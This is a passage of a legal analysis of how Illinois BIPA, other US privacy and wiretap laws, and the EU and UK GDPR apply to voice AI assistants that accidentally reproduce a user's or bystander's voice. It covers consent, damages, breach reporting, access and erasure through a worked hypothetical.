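A claim is stronger when the software labels speakers than when an assistant only converses. To print "Speaker 1" and "Speaker 2" beside the right sentences, software has to tell the speakers apart. If each participant joins from a separate device, it can rely on the audio channels and may never analyse the voices. If several people share a microphone, it has to compare how they sound. A defendant could still cite Zellmer, because "Speaker 2" is not a name. That defence is much harder to maintain once the software replaces the label with a participant's name or recognises the same voice at next week's meeting. Barnes & Thornburg therefore advises companies to check whether their products attribute speech to particular speakers.

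Zaluda v. Apple, which concerns Siri, is the pending case most directly relevant to Ana. It has been before the Circuit Court of Cook County since December 2019, and the court certified a class of Illinois Siri users on 29 January 2026, according to the complaint in Lacour's case. Certification allows the users, who number in the millions, to sue together, but it does not decide whether Siri makes voiceprints. Because the case is in a state court, an appeal could eventually bring the meaning of "voiceprint" before the Illinois Supreme Court.

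## Other US privacy statutes and the size of the damages

Ana can bring her own biometric claim because she lives and works in Illinois. If the conversation had taken place in Texas, only the attorney general could sue under the state's biometric statute. In California, she would have no claim under the state's main privacy law unless there had been a data breach. Both states protect some of the same data as Illinois but give individuals much less power to enforce the rules, which changes how much a company could lose.

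### Texas

Texas's *Business and Commerce Code* explicitly protects voiceprints but, like BIPA, does not define them. A company that captures one for a commercial purpose must first inform the person and obtain consent. Consent need not be written, so a spoken "yes" at the start of a conversation might be enough. The company must destroy the voiceprint within a year after the purpose for capturing it expires.

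Texas is stricter than Illinois about disclosure. A user's consent allows a deployer to disclose her voiceprint only to identify her if she disappears or dies, so the deployer could not rely on ordinary consent to pass it to a developer.

A Texas exemption in force since 1 January 2026 probably removes most voice assistants from these rules. It covers the training, processing or storage of biometric identifiers involved in developing or offering AI systems, unless someone uses or deploys a system "for the purpose of uniquely identifying a specific individual". An assistant that encodes speech only to hold a conversation does not have that purpose. The exemption depends on the system's purpose, whereas federal courts applying BIPA have asked whether a company could identify a speaker.

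The attorney general could object that the exemption does not mention capture, the act that requires consent. That reading is hard to reconcile with another clause, which applies the rules on possession and destruction when a company captures an identifier to train AI and later uses it for an unrelated commercial purpose. The clause would add little if those rules applied from the start.

Texas also exempts AI that a company deploys to prevent deception or preserve a system's integrity. A developer could argue that the exemption covers a program that measures users' voices to block copies of them, although the same program might strengthen a BIPA claim in Illinois.

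The Texas Attorney General's *Texas Capture Or Use Of Biometric Identifier Act* page states that the office has exclusive authority to enforce the law, with penalties of up to $25,000 per violation. Meta paid Texas $1.4 billion in 2024, according to the complaint in Loevy & Loevy's *Marin v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026). At the maximum penalty, that equals 56,000 violations, far fewer than the company's millions of users in the state. In 2025, Google agreed to pay Texas $1.375 billion to settle several privacy claims, including one that it had captured voiceprints through products such as Google Assistant. Both settlements predate the AI exemption, and neither produced a ruling on how to count violations.

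Some companies have avoided the Illinois and Texas laws by withholding features. Loevy & Loevy allege that Meta excluded only those two states from an AI feature that translates speech in users' videos. Swift (2026), in *Meta loss in US biometric privacy case in Ill. underscores facial-filter risks*, reports that plaintiffs in a separate case over face filters said Meta had switched off Messenger's filters in the same states in 2022.

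### Washington and California

Washington's 2017 biometric law includes voiceprints in its definition of protected data but excludes any audio recording "or data generated therefrom" (Washington State Legislature, *RCW 19.375.010*). Software usually computes a voiceprint from recorded sound, so the exclusion removes nearly all protection for voiceprints. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Washington's New Biometric Privacy Law* (2017) warned that courts might read the law to exclude speaker recognition. A developer would argue that audio tokens, and anything a model computes from them, are data generated from a recording.

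The law also applies only when a company enrols an identifier in a database for a commercial purpose. Under the Washington State Legislature's *Enrollment, disclosure, and retention of biometric identifiers*, the company then need only give notice, obtain consent or provide a way to prevent later commercial use. Eduverse's *Washington — RCW 19.375 (biometric identifiers)* explains that enrolment involves matching the data to a specific individual, that a commercial purpose means marketing-related sale or disclosure, and that individuals cannot sue. An assistant that only converses with Ana does not enrol her biometric data, or sell or disclose it for marketing.

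Washington's newer My Health My Data Act is more promising for users. Despite its name, it covers biometric data in general, including voice recordings from which someone can extract an identifying template, and consumers can sue under it. But Quarles' *Diving into the Washington My Health My Data Act* notes that the Act does not protect people acting in an employment context. It would not protect Ana and Ben, who are both at work, even if their office were in Seattle.

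The California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA) has the widest definition of biometric information among the general privacy laws discussed here. It includes voice recordings from which a voiceprint can be extracted, so a company cannot escape the definition by keeping only the recording, as Meta tried to do under BIPA in Delgado. The definition also requires that someone use the data, or intend to use it, to establish a person's identity. A deployer that only holds conversations could argue that it does not meet this condition. But a recording linked to a user's account is still personal information, and the Act's general rules on notice, access and deletion apply.

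The CCPA usually requires notice before collection rather than consent. Individuals can sue only over data breaches, as Swift notes, while the attorney general and the California Privacy Protection Agency enforce the rest. A Californian whose voice turned up in a stranger's session might try to argue that this was a breach. That argument would be much harder to make about four seconds of copied speech that only the user heard.

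| Law | Voice data covered | Duty to the person | Who can sue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois, BIPA | Voiceprints | Written notice and a written release | The individual |
| Texas | Voiceprints, with a broad exemption for AI systems not used to identify people | Notice and consent in any form | The attorney general |
| Washington, 2017 law | Voiceprints, but not data generated from audio recordings | Notice, consent or a way to prevent later commercial use | The attorney general |
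| California, CCPA | Also recordings that could yield a voiceprint, if used or intended to establish identity | Notice, with a right to limit some uses | The attorney general and the privacy agency; individuals only after a data breach |

### Wiretap claims against voice agents

Where biometric law gives an individual no claim, lawyers often turn to wiretap law. It protects the contents of a conversation, so the plaintiff need not prove that anyone made a voiceprint. The California Invasion of Privacy Act (CIPA) also allows damages of $5,000 per violation without proof of financial loss.

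*The Call is Coming from Inside the AI as Wiretap Claims Multiply* (Bleicher and Landis, 2026) describes a typical suit, Thompson v. SoundHound AI. A woman called a Chipotle restaurant and reached a voice agent supplied by SoundHound. She alleges that it transcribed the call as she spoke, took her name and card number, and kept the information to improve SoundHound's models. A notice told her that the call "will be recorded", but she says it did not mention that another company would receive the call and use it for its own purposes. Her claims rely on three sections of CIPA. Section 631 forbids intercepting communications in transit, section 632 forbids recording confidential conversations without everyone's consent, and section 632.7 covers calls on mobile and cordless phones.

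Under section 631, a party to a conversation cannot be liable for intercepting it. The restaurant is a party, but its vendor may count either as the restaurant's tool, like a tape recorder, or as an outsider listening in. Federal judges in California disagree about how to decide which. In Graham v. Noom (2021), the judge treated a software vendor as an extension of its client because the plaintiffs had not alleged that it used the data for itself. In Javier v. Assurance IQ (2023), another judge held that a vendor is an outsider if it is capable of using the communications for its own purposes, whether or not it does. A third judge applied that test to Google's call-centre AI in Ambriz v. Google (2025) and allowed the callers' claims to proceed.

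Some section 631 claims therefore depend on what the vendor could do with the audio. Thompson's lawyers may satisfy either test, because they quote SoundHound's privacy policy, which describes using conversations to improve its services. In a wiretap case, capability means being able to exploit what callers said, whereas under BIPA it means being able to identify them by voice. A developer that cannot use its clients' audio for its own purposes has a good answer to the wiretap claim, but it might still be making voiceprints.

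Ana chose to speak to the assistant, so the deployer is a party to her conversation. If she were in California, her section 631 argument would be against a separate developer. The copied voice would not strengthen that argument, because any interception happens when the system takes in her words. It helps Ben that he was not speaking to the assistant, but he would have trouble calling a conversation confidential if people at nearby desks could hear it. Illinois's own eavesdropping law generally requires everyone's consent to the secret recording of a private conversation. Ana knows the assistant is listening, but Ben and a customer on the line may not.

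The federal Wiretap Act is harder to use because one party's consent is normally enough. An exception covers anyone who intercepts a conversation in order to commit a separate crime or tort. In Chamberlain v. Granola, a suit over a note-taking program that captures sound from its user's computer without visibly joining the meeting, the plaintiff argues that the exception applies because of Granola's alleged breaches of CIPA and other laws. An accidental copy of a user's voice would not support that argument, because nobody recorded the user in order to make one. At least one court has rejected a federal claim over an AI call centre that operated without callers' consent, according to Covington's *Use of AI Call Center Without Consent Not a Federal Wiretap Violation* (2026).

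Plaintiffs in federal court must also show a concrete injury, a requirement known as standing. In July 2026, a judge dismissed Thele v. Google, over AI features in Gmail, Chat and Meet, because the plaintiffs had not identified any personal information that Google's AI actually accessed. They have since amended their complaint. Ana would have a stronger case for standing if she had a recording of the assistant using her voice. Bleicher and Landis suggest that Thompson made only state-law claims to stay in California's courts, where standing rules can be less strict.

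### How BIPA damages are counted

BIPA allows a person to recover $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one, or her actual loss if that is greater. Ana would rarely benefit from claiming actual loss, because she would have to connect the loss to the collection of her voiceprint. If a customer acted on words that the assistant spoke in Ana's voice, the loss came from the copied speech, which happened after the collection.

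Each fixed sum is modest, but the total depends on how a court counts violations. In Cothron v. White Castle, an employee of the restaurant chain had to scan her fingerprint whenever she used a company computer system. The Illinois Supreme Court held in 2023 that a new claim arises with every scan. White Castle warned that its liability to the whole class could exceed $17 billion. The court replied that the legislature was the right body to deal with excessive damages, and asked it to clarify its intent.

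The Illinois legislature limited damages under the Biometric Information Privacy Act in an amendment that took effect on 2 August 2024. A company that repeatedly collects the same biometric identifier from the same person by the same method now commits a single violation of section 15(b), and the person is entitled to "at most, one recovery". The same limit applies to repeated disclosures to the same recipient under section 15(d).

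Suppose that an assistant has 2,000 Illinois users and captures a voiceprint from each of them five times. The total under one subsection is:

damages = people × violations counted per person × amount per violation

| How the court counts | Negligent | Intentional or reckless |
|---|---|---|
| Every capture | $10 million | $50 million |
| Once per person | $2 million | $10 million |

The method of counting may also determine which court hears the case. Class actions of this kind usually reach federal court through a statute that requires more than $5 million to be at stake. In the example, negligence damages exceed $5 million if every capture counts, but not if each person recovers only once. Thompson Coburn's *Seventh Circuit Holds BIPA Damages Amendment Applies Retroactively* advises companies to reconsider their choice of court for this reason.

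The amendment plainly applies to conversations that take place now. Its effect on suits already pending in August 2024 was less certain until the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court whose territory includes Illinois, ruled on three of them together. One plaintiff, a truck driver named Reginald Clay, said a railway had collected his fingerprints about 1,500 times. If the railway had acted intentionally, he could have claimed $7.5 million for himself alone.

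In *Clay v. Union Pacific Railroad Company*, Brennan (2026) held for the court that the new limit applies to pending cases. Illinois courts apply procedural changes to existing suits, and they treat a change in the available remedy as procedural. The plaintiffs argued that turning 1,500 violations into one altered the substance of their rights. Brennan answered that *Cothron* had decided only when a claim arises under section 15, while the amendment changed section 20, which sets the damages. He added that BIPA permits but does not require courts to award damages, so the plaintiffs had never been guaranteed any sum.

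This reasoning leaves Cothron's timing rule in place. BIPA claims expire after five years, but each capture creates a new claim, so someone who began using an assistant seven years ago can still sue over last month's conversation.

The Seventh Circuit was predicting how the Illinois Supreme Court would rule, and Vedder's *BIPA Bellwether* (2026) cautions that the state court could disagree. Illinois appellate courts had not addressed the question when Thompson Coburn wrote about the Seventh Circuit's decision, so older cases in state court carry more risk for defendants.

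The amendment also leaves room for disputes about newer claims because it does not define "the same method of collection". If a deployer encodes a user's speech to hold a conversation and separately computes a speaker embedding to block copies, the user could argue that these are different methods and that she should recover twice.

Plaintiffs also try to multiply the damages by the number of duties a company broke. In the Marin complaint, Loevy & Loevy claim a separate sum for each of section 15's five subsections, which would come to $5,000 per person for negligence and $25,000 for recklessness. They cite Clay, but that decision concerned repeated violations and did not consider whether sums under different subsections can be added together. Its closing passage favours defendants, since it limits a plaintiff with thousands of section 15 claims to one recovery. The Act's wording gives the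 plaintiffs a better argument, because it still provides damages for "each violation" and limits only repeated breaches of section 15(b) or 15(d).

### When the class is every user

Two thousand users would be a tiny class for a popular assistant. In Zaluda v. Apple, the suit over Siri, the proposed class includes every Illinois resident who has used Siri on an Apple device since 19 September 2014, according to Maatman, Ryan and Zmick's *Illinois State Court Grants Certification Of BIPA Class Comprised Of Customers*. Apple's records showed more than 13 million Apple IDs with an Illinois billing address and a device that could run Siri. A former head of Siri testified that 20 to 30 percent of device owners switch it on, which gives an estimate of 2.6 to 3.9 million users. The estimate is rough, since Illinois has fewer than 13 million residents and some people must have more than one ID.

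Liability under one subsection would be $2.6 billion to $3.9 billion for negligent violations, at $1,000 per person, and $13 billion to $19.5 billion for reckless ones. Under the old method, which counted every request separately, even the lowest estimate would rise to an absurd $949 billion for negligence if 2.6 million people each made one request a day for a year.

A court is unlikely to award anything close to that. In Cothron, the Illinois Supreme Court found no sign that the Act was intended to destroy businesses, and it observed that a judge in a class action could set damages that deter violations without doing so. Companies also tend to settle for much less than the statutory amounts. Biometric Update's *Amazon can’t block BIPA voice biometrics case even though federal case failed* describes a $4 million settlement by Incode, an identity-verification company, with estimated payments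 of $65 to $240 per person. Lytx, which makes cameras for vehicles, agreed to pay $4.25 million in a case covering about 85,000 drivers, or $50 each before costs. The total can still be large when the class is big, as in Meta's $650 million settlement over face recognition on Facebook.

Apple argued that the users' circumstances were too varied for a single case because Siri is optional, people activate it in different ways and the software changed over the years. Judge Michael Mullen rejected these arguments in January 2026. According to the evidence before him, Siri's speech recognition "automatically and uniformly computes biometric feature vectors" from everything each user says to it, and those vectors can identify a speaker. If the court later finds that the vectors are voiceprints, users could swear that they used Siri in Illinois, and their statements could be checked against Apple's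 account and location records.

The same argument would suit a class action over a speech-to-speech model, which encodes everyone's speech in the same way. A class limited to people whose voices the assistant had copied would be much harder to assemble, because the copies are rare and differ from one another, and many users would have no recording. Lawyers would therefore have good reason to sue on behalf of every user, although that class might omit Ben, since the deployer's account records would not show that he had spoken.

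### Exemptions, territory and arbitration

BIPA exempts financial institutions, and courts have extended the exemption to companies that check customers' identities for them. Charles Schwab, a brokerage, used Nuance's software to compare callers' voices with stored representations of its customers' voices. This is a clear case of voice identification, but Judge Frank Easterbrook held that Nuance was exempt, in the opinion reproduced in Law.co's *Norma Cisneros v. Nuance Communications, Inc* (2026). BIPA uses a federal banking law's definition of a financial institution, which includes activities that the Federal Reserve considers closely related to banking, such as authenticating people who carry out transactions.

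Easterbrook limited the exemption to authenticating Schwab's customers in financial transactions. A general-purpose assistant that chats with office workers does not qualify. If a bank offered the assistant, the bank itself would be exempt, but the developer would need to show that its own work was a financial activity. Generating conversation is harder to fit into the Federal Reserve's list of such activities than checking identities.

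Easterbrook also remarked in passing that Nuance's stored data apparently could not be used to imitate a caller, and he called such systems "inherently secure". Ana could use this remark in her favor, because her assistant has already imitated her. Easterbrook made it while doubting whether the plaintiff had standing to complain about Nuance's retention schedules, but federal plaintiffs do have standing to claim that a company collected their data without consent.

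Geography is a more serious obstacle. In McGoveran v. Amazon Web Services, Illinois residents had called John Hancock about their retirement accounts. The calls went through Amazon's servers in Virginia to Pindrop, a voice-authentication company in Georgia, and John Hancock operated from Massachusetts, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Third Circuit affirms dismissal of BIPA claims against Amazon and Pindrop* (2026). Only the callers and their phones were in Illinois. The Third Circuit held in May 2026 that BIPA did not apply because the alleged misconduct had not occurred "primarily and substantially" in the state. Mehta's *Is Your Voiceprint Protected?* explains that the court also agreed that Amazon had not collected any biometric data, since Pindrop did the voice analysis. That finding would help a deployer that only passes audio to a developer's model.

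If a server in Virginia did all the encoding of Ana's speech, her facts would look much like those in McGoveran, and she would have to persuade a court not to follow that case. She might answer that the deployer's software began the process on her computer in Illinois, but this could lead to a different problem. In August 2026, the Seventh Circuit held that Samsung did not possess or collect face data merely because its software created the data on customers' own phones, according to Mayer Brown's *Seventh Circuit Holds That BIPA Does Not Reach Biometric Data That Remains* (2026). Ana's strongest argument would be that software on her Illinois computer turned her voice into biometric data and then sent the data to the company.

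State courts may be more receptive. Biometric Update reports that in February 2025, the judge who had decided the Amazon case at trial level refused to block a parallel suit in Illinois, partly because the state's courts apply a different standard for standing.

A clause choosing California law is less likely to protect a company. Swift reports that in February 2026, Judge Nancy Rosenstengel applied Illinois law to the suit over Messenger's face filters, as Illston had in Delgado. California law would have ended that case, because the plaintiffs had sued only under BIPA.

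An arbitration clause could reduce the damages more. Many technology companies' terms ban class actions and require users to take disputes to a private arbitrator individually. In AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion (2011), the US Supreme Court held that federal law overrides state rules against such bans. If Ana accepted a clause like this, she could probably pursue only her own $1,000 or $5,000, a claim few lawyers would take on by itself. Some law firms respond by filing thousands of individual arbitrations at once, and the company has to pay a fee for each.

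Ben accepted no terms, so the deployer would generally have no arbitration agreement to enforce against him. If he could prove that the assistant took his voiceprint, he could bring the claim in court and seek to represent other bystanders.

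## How European data protection law treats a copied voice

Under BIPA, Ana has to prove that a company made a voiceprint to show that it owed her any duty. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), formally *Regulation (EU) 2016/679* (2016), covers even an ordinary recording of her voice, because it applies to "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person". The dispute in Europe would therefore be about which duties the company breached. Whether the strictest duty applies depends on why the company processed her voice.

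The GDPR applies to companies established in the EU and to companies elsewhere that offer services to people there. If Ana and Ben worked in Dublin instead of Illinois, a deployer in California could not avoid the GDPR by encoding Ana's speech on a server in Virginia. The server's location might be a successful defense under BIPA.

### When a voice becomes biometric data

The deployer holds Ana's recordings under her account, so they are her personal data. Ben has no account, so his recorded speech is personal data only if someone could realistically identify him. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, held in EDPS v SRB (2025) that the same data can be personal for one organisation and not for another, depending on each one's means of identifying the person. If someone says Ben's name during the conversation, or the assistant can search a staff directory, he is probably identifiable.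 A few muffled words from an unknown speaker may not be enough to identify the person.

Biometric data is a narrower category than personal data. Under Article 4(14) of the GDPR, it must result from "specific technical processing" of a person's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics, and it must allow or confirm the person's unique identification. Thomas Helbing's *Biometric Data (Article 4(14) GDPR)*, a lawyer's commentary, stresses that a bodily characteristic is not biometric data simply because it exists.

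A stored recording therefore doesn't qualify as biometric data by itself. Audio tokens result from technical processing but, as under BIPA, they seem closer to a recording. The internal states of a speech model are a stronger candidate, since researchers have recognised speakers from them, and a speaker embedding is again the clearest case. An imperfect match can still count, because biometric systems always identify people with some degree of probability, according to PANELFIT's *Biometric data*, guidance from an EU-funded research project.

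The European Data Protection Board, through which national regulators coordinate their reading of the GDPR, describes voice data as inherently biometric in its *Guidelines 02/2021 on Virtual Voice Assistants* (2021). This is difficult to reconcile with the GDPR's definition of biometric data, which requires specific technical processing. The conflict has little practical effect, because biometric data gets no special protection until a company uses it to uniquely identify someone.

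### Why the strict rule depends on purpose

Article 9 of *Regulation (EU) 2016/679* prohibits processing biometric data "for the purpose of uniquely identifying a natural person" unless an exception applies, such as the person's explicit consent. Biometric data used in this way is special category data, like data about health or religion.

The GDPR combines the two tests that separate Illinois from Texas. Voice data is biometric if it can be used to establish or confirm who someone is, and Article 9 covers biometric data only if the company processes it for that purpose. When an assistant encodes Ana's voice only to answer her, the purpose is not to identify her, so on the wording of Article 9, ordinary encoding falls outside the prohibition. The same is true of the accidental copy, since nobody made it to identify her.

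Ana's lawyer could cite Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt (2023), in which the Court of Justice held that Article 9 can apply even if a company did not set out to obtain sensitive information. But that case concerned browsing data that could reveal a person's political opinions or sexual orientation, for example, and Article 9 sets a purpose condition for biometric data but not for those categories. The argument is more promising for what Ana's voice reveals. If she tells the assistant about an illness, the recording contains health data whatever the deployer intended.

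A single product feature can also make Article 9 apply. In 2019, the UK's data protection regulator, then applying the GDPR, ordered the tax authority to delete the voiceprints of about five million callers because the authority had enrolled them in a voice-login system without explicit consent. Mondaq's *European Data Protection Board Issues Draft Guidance on Virtual Voice Assistants* (2021) explains that the board expects such features to offer an equivalent option to users who refuse and to store the voiceprint on the user's own device.

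Safeguards against copying are harder to classify. A program that compares the assistant's output with Ana's voice checks whether the voice is hers, which a regulator could reasonably call unique identification. Comparing the output only with the preset voice carries less risk, as it does under BIPA.

### A lawful basis for listening and replying

Even where Article 9 does not apply, a company needs one of the six lawful bases in Article 6 for everything it does with personal data. For Ana, the obvious basis is contract, because the deployer cannot answer her without processing her speech. The ePrivacy Directive also requires consent to store or read information on a user's device, unless this is strictly necessary for a service the user has asked for. Fox Rothschild's *European Privacy Guidelines Issued For Virtual Voice Assistants* notes that the board's final guidelines apply this rule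 to assistants because they always work through a physical device. Ana's request covers the reply but not later uses of the recording.

Ben has no contract with the deployer, so the deployer would have to rely on legitimate interests instead. This basis requires that the deployer has a genuine interest, that the processing is necessary to pursue it, and that the person's own interests and rights do not outweigh it. Picking up a few of Ben's words while serving Ana could pass this test, but keeping them for a year would be much harder to justify. The board's guidelines recommend filtering out background voices and deleting speech captured by accident if the company has no lawful basis for keeping it.

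Ben is also entitled to information about the processing. In a 2025 case about body cameras worn by Stockholm ticket inspectors, the Court of Justice held that people recorded in this way must receive the basic information at the time. For an office assistant, a visible notice might be enough, with the details available elsewhere.

The four seconds in Ana's voice are harder to justify under any of these bases. Answering her did not require imitating her, so the contract does not obviously cover the imitation. The deployer could fairly reply that it carried out one lawful operation, generating an answer, and that the wrong voice was a defect in the result. But the GDPR defines processing as any operation performed on personal data and does not require intent.

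Ana would do better to rely on the rules about accuracy, security and design than on purpose limitation, which forbids reusing data for a purpose incompatible with the original one. Purpose limitation fits this event poorly because nobody chose a new purpose.

### Words that Ana never said

These rules protect Ana only if the synthetic sentence is her personal data. In Nowak (2017), the Court of Justice held that information relates to a person if it is linked to them by its content, purpose or effect. The sentence is linked to Ana by its content, because the model derived the sound from her speech and people who know her could recognise it. If a customer believes that she agreed to a price, the sentence is also linked to her by its effect. It can be her personal data even though she never said the words, because the GDPR gives people a right to correct false data about themselves, which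 would make no sense if false data could not be personal.

Opinion 28/2024 on AI models (EDPB, 2024) also supports Ana, because it treats a model fine-tuned on someone's recordings to mimic their voice as containing that person's data. Her assistant is different in that nobody built it to mimic her, and when it copies her by accident, it usually does so from the current conversation, not from its training. Still, the example suggests that the board regards the ability to reproduce a person's voice as information about that person. A chance resemblance in a stranger's session would be a weaker case, because nobody used Ana's data to produce it.

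The GDPR requires data to be accurate for the purpose for which a company holds it. A deployer's log that labels the four seconds as the assistant's output is accurate, but a call transcript that attributes them to Ana is not, and she can demand a correction. Article 19 then requires the deployer to tell each recipient of the data about the correction, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. This remedy is useful in the variant with a customer on the line, because the deployer may have to tell the customer that Ana never agreed to anything.

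### Keeping the audio and training on it

A company may keep personal data only as long as the purpose for holding it requires. Keeping the audio for a short time to investigate faults is easy to defend, but the deployer cannot keep every conversation indefinitely in case one contains a copied voice.

Training is a separate purpose and needs its own lawful basis. In its 2021 guidelines, the board doubts that a contract to answer questions normally covers improving the product. Opinion 28/2024 accepts that legitimate interests can support the development and deployment of a model, provided the company applies the three-part test properly. One factor is what people can reasonably expect. Ana expects the assistant to process her voice so that it can answer her, but she may not expect the company to train a later model on it.

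Training also raises the question of whether the finished model still contains her data. The board does not accept that a model is anonymous just because it stores parameters instead of recordings. According to *European Data Protection Board adopts opinion on AI Models*, the test is how likely it is that someone could identify people whose data went into the model, or extract their data by querying it. The early version of the speech model Moshi that could complete a training recording from its opening seconds would probably fail this test. A model that no longer reproduces recordings is harder to judge, because it might still speak new sentences in a training speaker's voice.

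A company that deploys another company's AI model can face problems if the developer trained it unlawfully. In its opinion on AI models, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) expects the deployer to check, in proportion to the risk, whether the training was lawful. According to *The EDPB Releases an Opinion on AI Model Development and Deployment*, regulators can order a company to delete the training data or even the model itself.

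### Who is responsible, and for what design

The GDPR divides responsibility between controllers, which decide why and how to process personal data, and processors, which process it on a controller's instructions under a written contract. When a deployer rents a model to run its assistant, the deployer is normally the controller and the developer is its processor. If the developer also uses Ana's recordings to improve its own models, it becomes a controller for that use because it has chosen the purpose. Her employer may also be a controller if it chose the assistant for its staff.

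Article 25 requires controllers to build data protection into their systems, taking into account the available technology, its cost and the risks. It does not require them to prevent every failure. But OpenAI described the risk of a model copying its user's voice, and a classifier for blocking it, in August 2024, so a deployer launching a similar product today could not easily argue that the risk was unknown or impossible to reduce.

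The choice of encoder may also matter. Researchers found it much harder to recognise speakers from SALM-Duplex's internal states than from Moshi's. A regulator might ask why an assistant needs to retain as much information about its users' identity as Moshi does. But the two models differ in other ways, so the comparison does not prove that a developer could discard this information without making the assistant worse.

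Article 25 binds the deployer as controller, but only the developer can retrain the model. The deployer's main options are to choose a different supplier, add its own checks or negotiate better terms.

A controller must also carry out an impact assessment under Article 35 before starting processing that is likely to pose a high risk. The assessment covers the processing, whether it is necessary, its risks and the measures against them. Lexgo's *New EDPB guidelines on virtual voice assistants* reports that the board thinks a voice assistant very likely needs one. The assessment should include accidental copying and its effects on people like Ben. If the risk would remain high despite the planned measures, the deployer must consult the regulator before launch.

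### When the company has to report the event

The GDPR defines a personal data breach as a breach of security that leads to the loss, alteration or destruction of personal data, or to unauthorised disclosure or access. A breach can be accidental. The controller must notify the regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone's rights and freedoms at risk. If the risk is high, the controller must also tell the people affected. A processor that discovers a breach must tell the controller without undue delay.

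A copied voice fits this definition only in some cases. When only Ana hears it, nothing has been disclosed to an outsider. When a customer hears it, the assistant has disclosed an imitation of Ana to someone else, but the deployer could argue that a model speaking in the wrong voice is a quality fault, not a security failure. Ana could plausibly answer that the deployer relied on a classifier to keep users' voices out of the output and that the classifier failed, though this argument is untested. A fault that sends one customer's audio into another's session is a conventional breach of confidentiality, whether or not a model is involved.

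The last column below applies the higher threshold that EU governments proposed in October 2026. It is not yet law.

| Variant | A personal data breach? | Report to the regulator today? | Report under the proposed threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana alone | Probably not | No | No |
| Customer on the line | Arguable | Yes, if it is a breach and the customer might act on the words | Only if serious harm to Ana is likely |
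| Ben's voice, heard by Ana | Arguable | Probably not, unless the copy causes trouble for Ben at work | Very unlikely |
| Another session, after a mix-up of accounts | Yes | Probably | Depends on what the stranger heard |
| Another session, from a model trained on Ana's voice | Arguable | Yes, if it is a breach and strangers could recognise her | Possibly, if the model keeps doing it |

The deployer must document every breach, even those it doesn't have to report, but it may struggle to notice them if it keeps only transcripts. The 72-hour reporting deadline starts when the deployer becomes aware of a breach, which could favour a company that never checks its assistant's output. However, such a company would have trouble explaining how it meets its separate duty to keep data secure.

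### Access and erasure

Article 15 gives Ana a right to a copy of her personal data. She could ask for her recordings, any embedding stored under her account and the four seconds of synthetic speech. The Court of Justice requires the copy to be a faithful and intelligible reproduction, so the company could not just tell her that it holds "audio data". This right would help her get the evidence she lacks, particularly if her voice turned up in a stranger's session. She could not use it to recover audio that the deployer has already lawfully deleted, and the deployer may have to remove parts of the recording to protect Ben.

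Ben can also request his data, but the deployer may reply that it cannot tell which voice is his. He could supply a sample for comparison. Matching it would mean processing biometric data to identify him, so he would probably have to give explicit consent to analysis he may have wanted to avoid.

Deleting stored recordings is technically simple, but removing a person's influence on a trained model is much harder. Training adjusts a very large number of parameters in response to all the data together, so no single group of them contains Ana's voice. The reliable method is to retrain the model without her recordings, which is expensive. Cheaper techniques try to remove particular material from an existing model, but it is difficult to prove that they have removed everything. A filter may keep the voice out of the model's output but leave the underlying information in place.

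In an ordinary accident, the model copies Ana's voice from the conversation's context, so deleting the session removes the sample it used. Erasing her voice from the model matters only if a company also trained on her recordings.

### Compensation and fines

BIPA offers fixed sums, whereas Article 82 of the GDPR compensates people for material or non-material damage they can prove. In Österreichische Post (2023), the Court of Justice held that a claim requires damage and a causal link as well as an infringement. But the court rejected a minimum level of seriousness for the damage, so a small amount of distress can qualify.

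Later rulings explain what counts as damage. In the 2023 Natsionalna agentsia za prihodite case, which followed a cyberattack on Bulgaria's tax authority, the court accepted that a well-founded fear of future misuse can be non-material damage. In MediaMarktSaturn (2024), a shop had handed a customer's documents to the wrong person and recovered them within half an hour, apparently before anyone read them. The court held that a purely hypothetical risk of misuse was not enough.

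Quirin Privatbank (2025) is closer to the variant with a customer on the line. A bank employee sent a message about a job applicant's salary negotiations to an outsider who knew the applicant. The Court of Justice held that negative feelings such as fear or annoyance can count as damage if the person proves that they had those feelings and that the infringement caused them. Ana could rely on this if a customer heard what sounded like Ana agreeing to a price and she spent days worrying about the consequences. If nobody else heard the copy, she could still claim for being shaken by it, but she would have to prove more than surprise.

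Compensation is likely to be small. In a 2024 case about data that strangers had collected from Facebook profiles, Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that loss of control over personal data is itself damage, and suggested that about €100 might be appropriate. Awards under Article 82 are meant to compensate, so courts may not increase them to punish the company.

Proving fault is easier for Ana than it would be in an ordinary negligence claim, because once she establishes an infringement that caused her damage, the controller must prove that it was not in any way responsible for the event that caused the damage. A deployer that knew the model sometimes copied voices would find that hard to prove. If the developer was only a processor, it would be liable for breaching its own duties under the GDPR or for departing from the deployer's instructions.

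Fines can be far larger. Breaches of the duties on design, impact assessment and notification carry a maximum fine of €10 million or 2 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For breaches of the basic principles, Article 9 or people's rights, the maximum is €20 million or 4 percent. In Deutsche Wohnen (2023), the Court of Justice held that a regulator can impose a fine only for intentional or negligent infringements. A company would therefore not be fined for a slip it could not have foreseen, but it probably would be fined for launching a product without testing for a published fault.

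### Differences in the United Kingdom

The *United Kingdom General Data Protection Regulation* (2016) is the version of the GDPR that the UK kept after leaving the EU and has since amended. It defines biometric data in substantially the same way, and still treats it as special category data only when it is processed to uniquely identify a person.

The UK regulator's 2024 guidance on biometric recognition is clearer than the EU board's voice guidelines. Under the UK guidance, a recording yields biometric data only after technical processing, and that data is special category data only if the purpose is to recognise someone. Recognition includes both finding a person in a database and confirming a claimed identity. Voice login would therefore involve special category data, but an assistant that only converses would not.

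Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a company responding to an access request only has to make a reasonable and proportionate search for the data. That could matter if Ana's copied voice is somewhere in a large archive of calls. In Farley v Paymaster (2025), a case about pension statements sent to old addresses, the Court of Appeal held that claimants seeking compensation need not meet a threshold of seriousness, but that a fear of misuse must be objectively well founded. This is close to the EU position.

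### What the Digital Omnibus would change

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a package of amendments to the GDPR and other laws known as the Digital Omnibus. The changes to the AI Act have become law, but the changes to the GDPR have not. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026. Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's text, and that Parliament should settle its own position in February 2027. The two institutions must then agree a final version.

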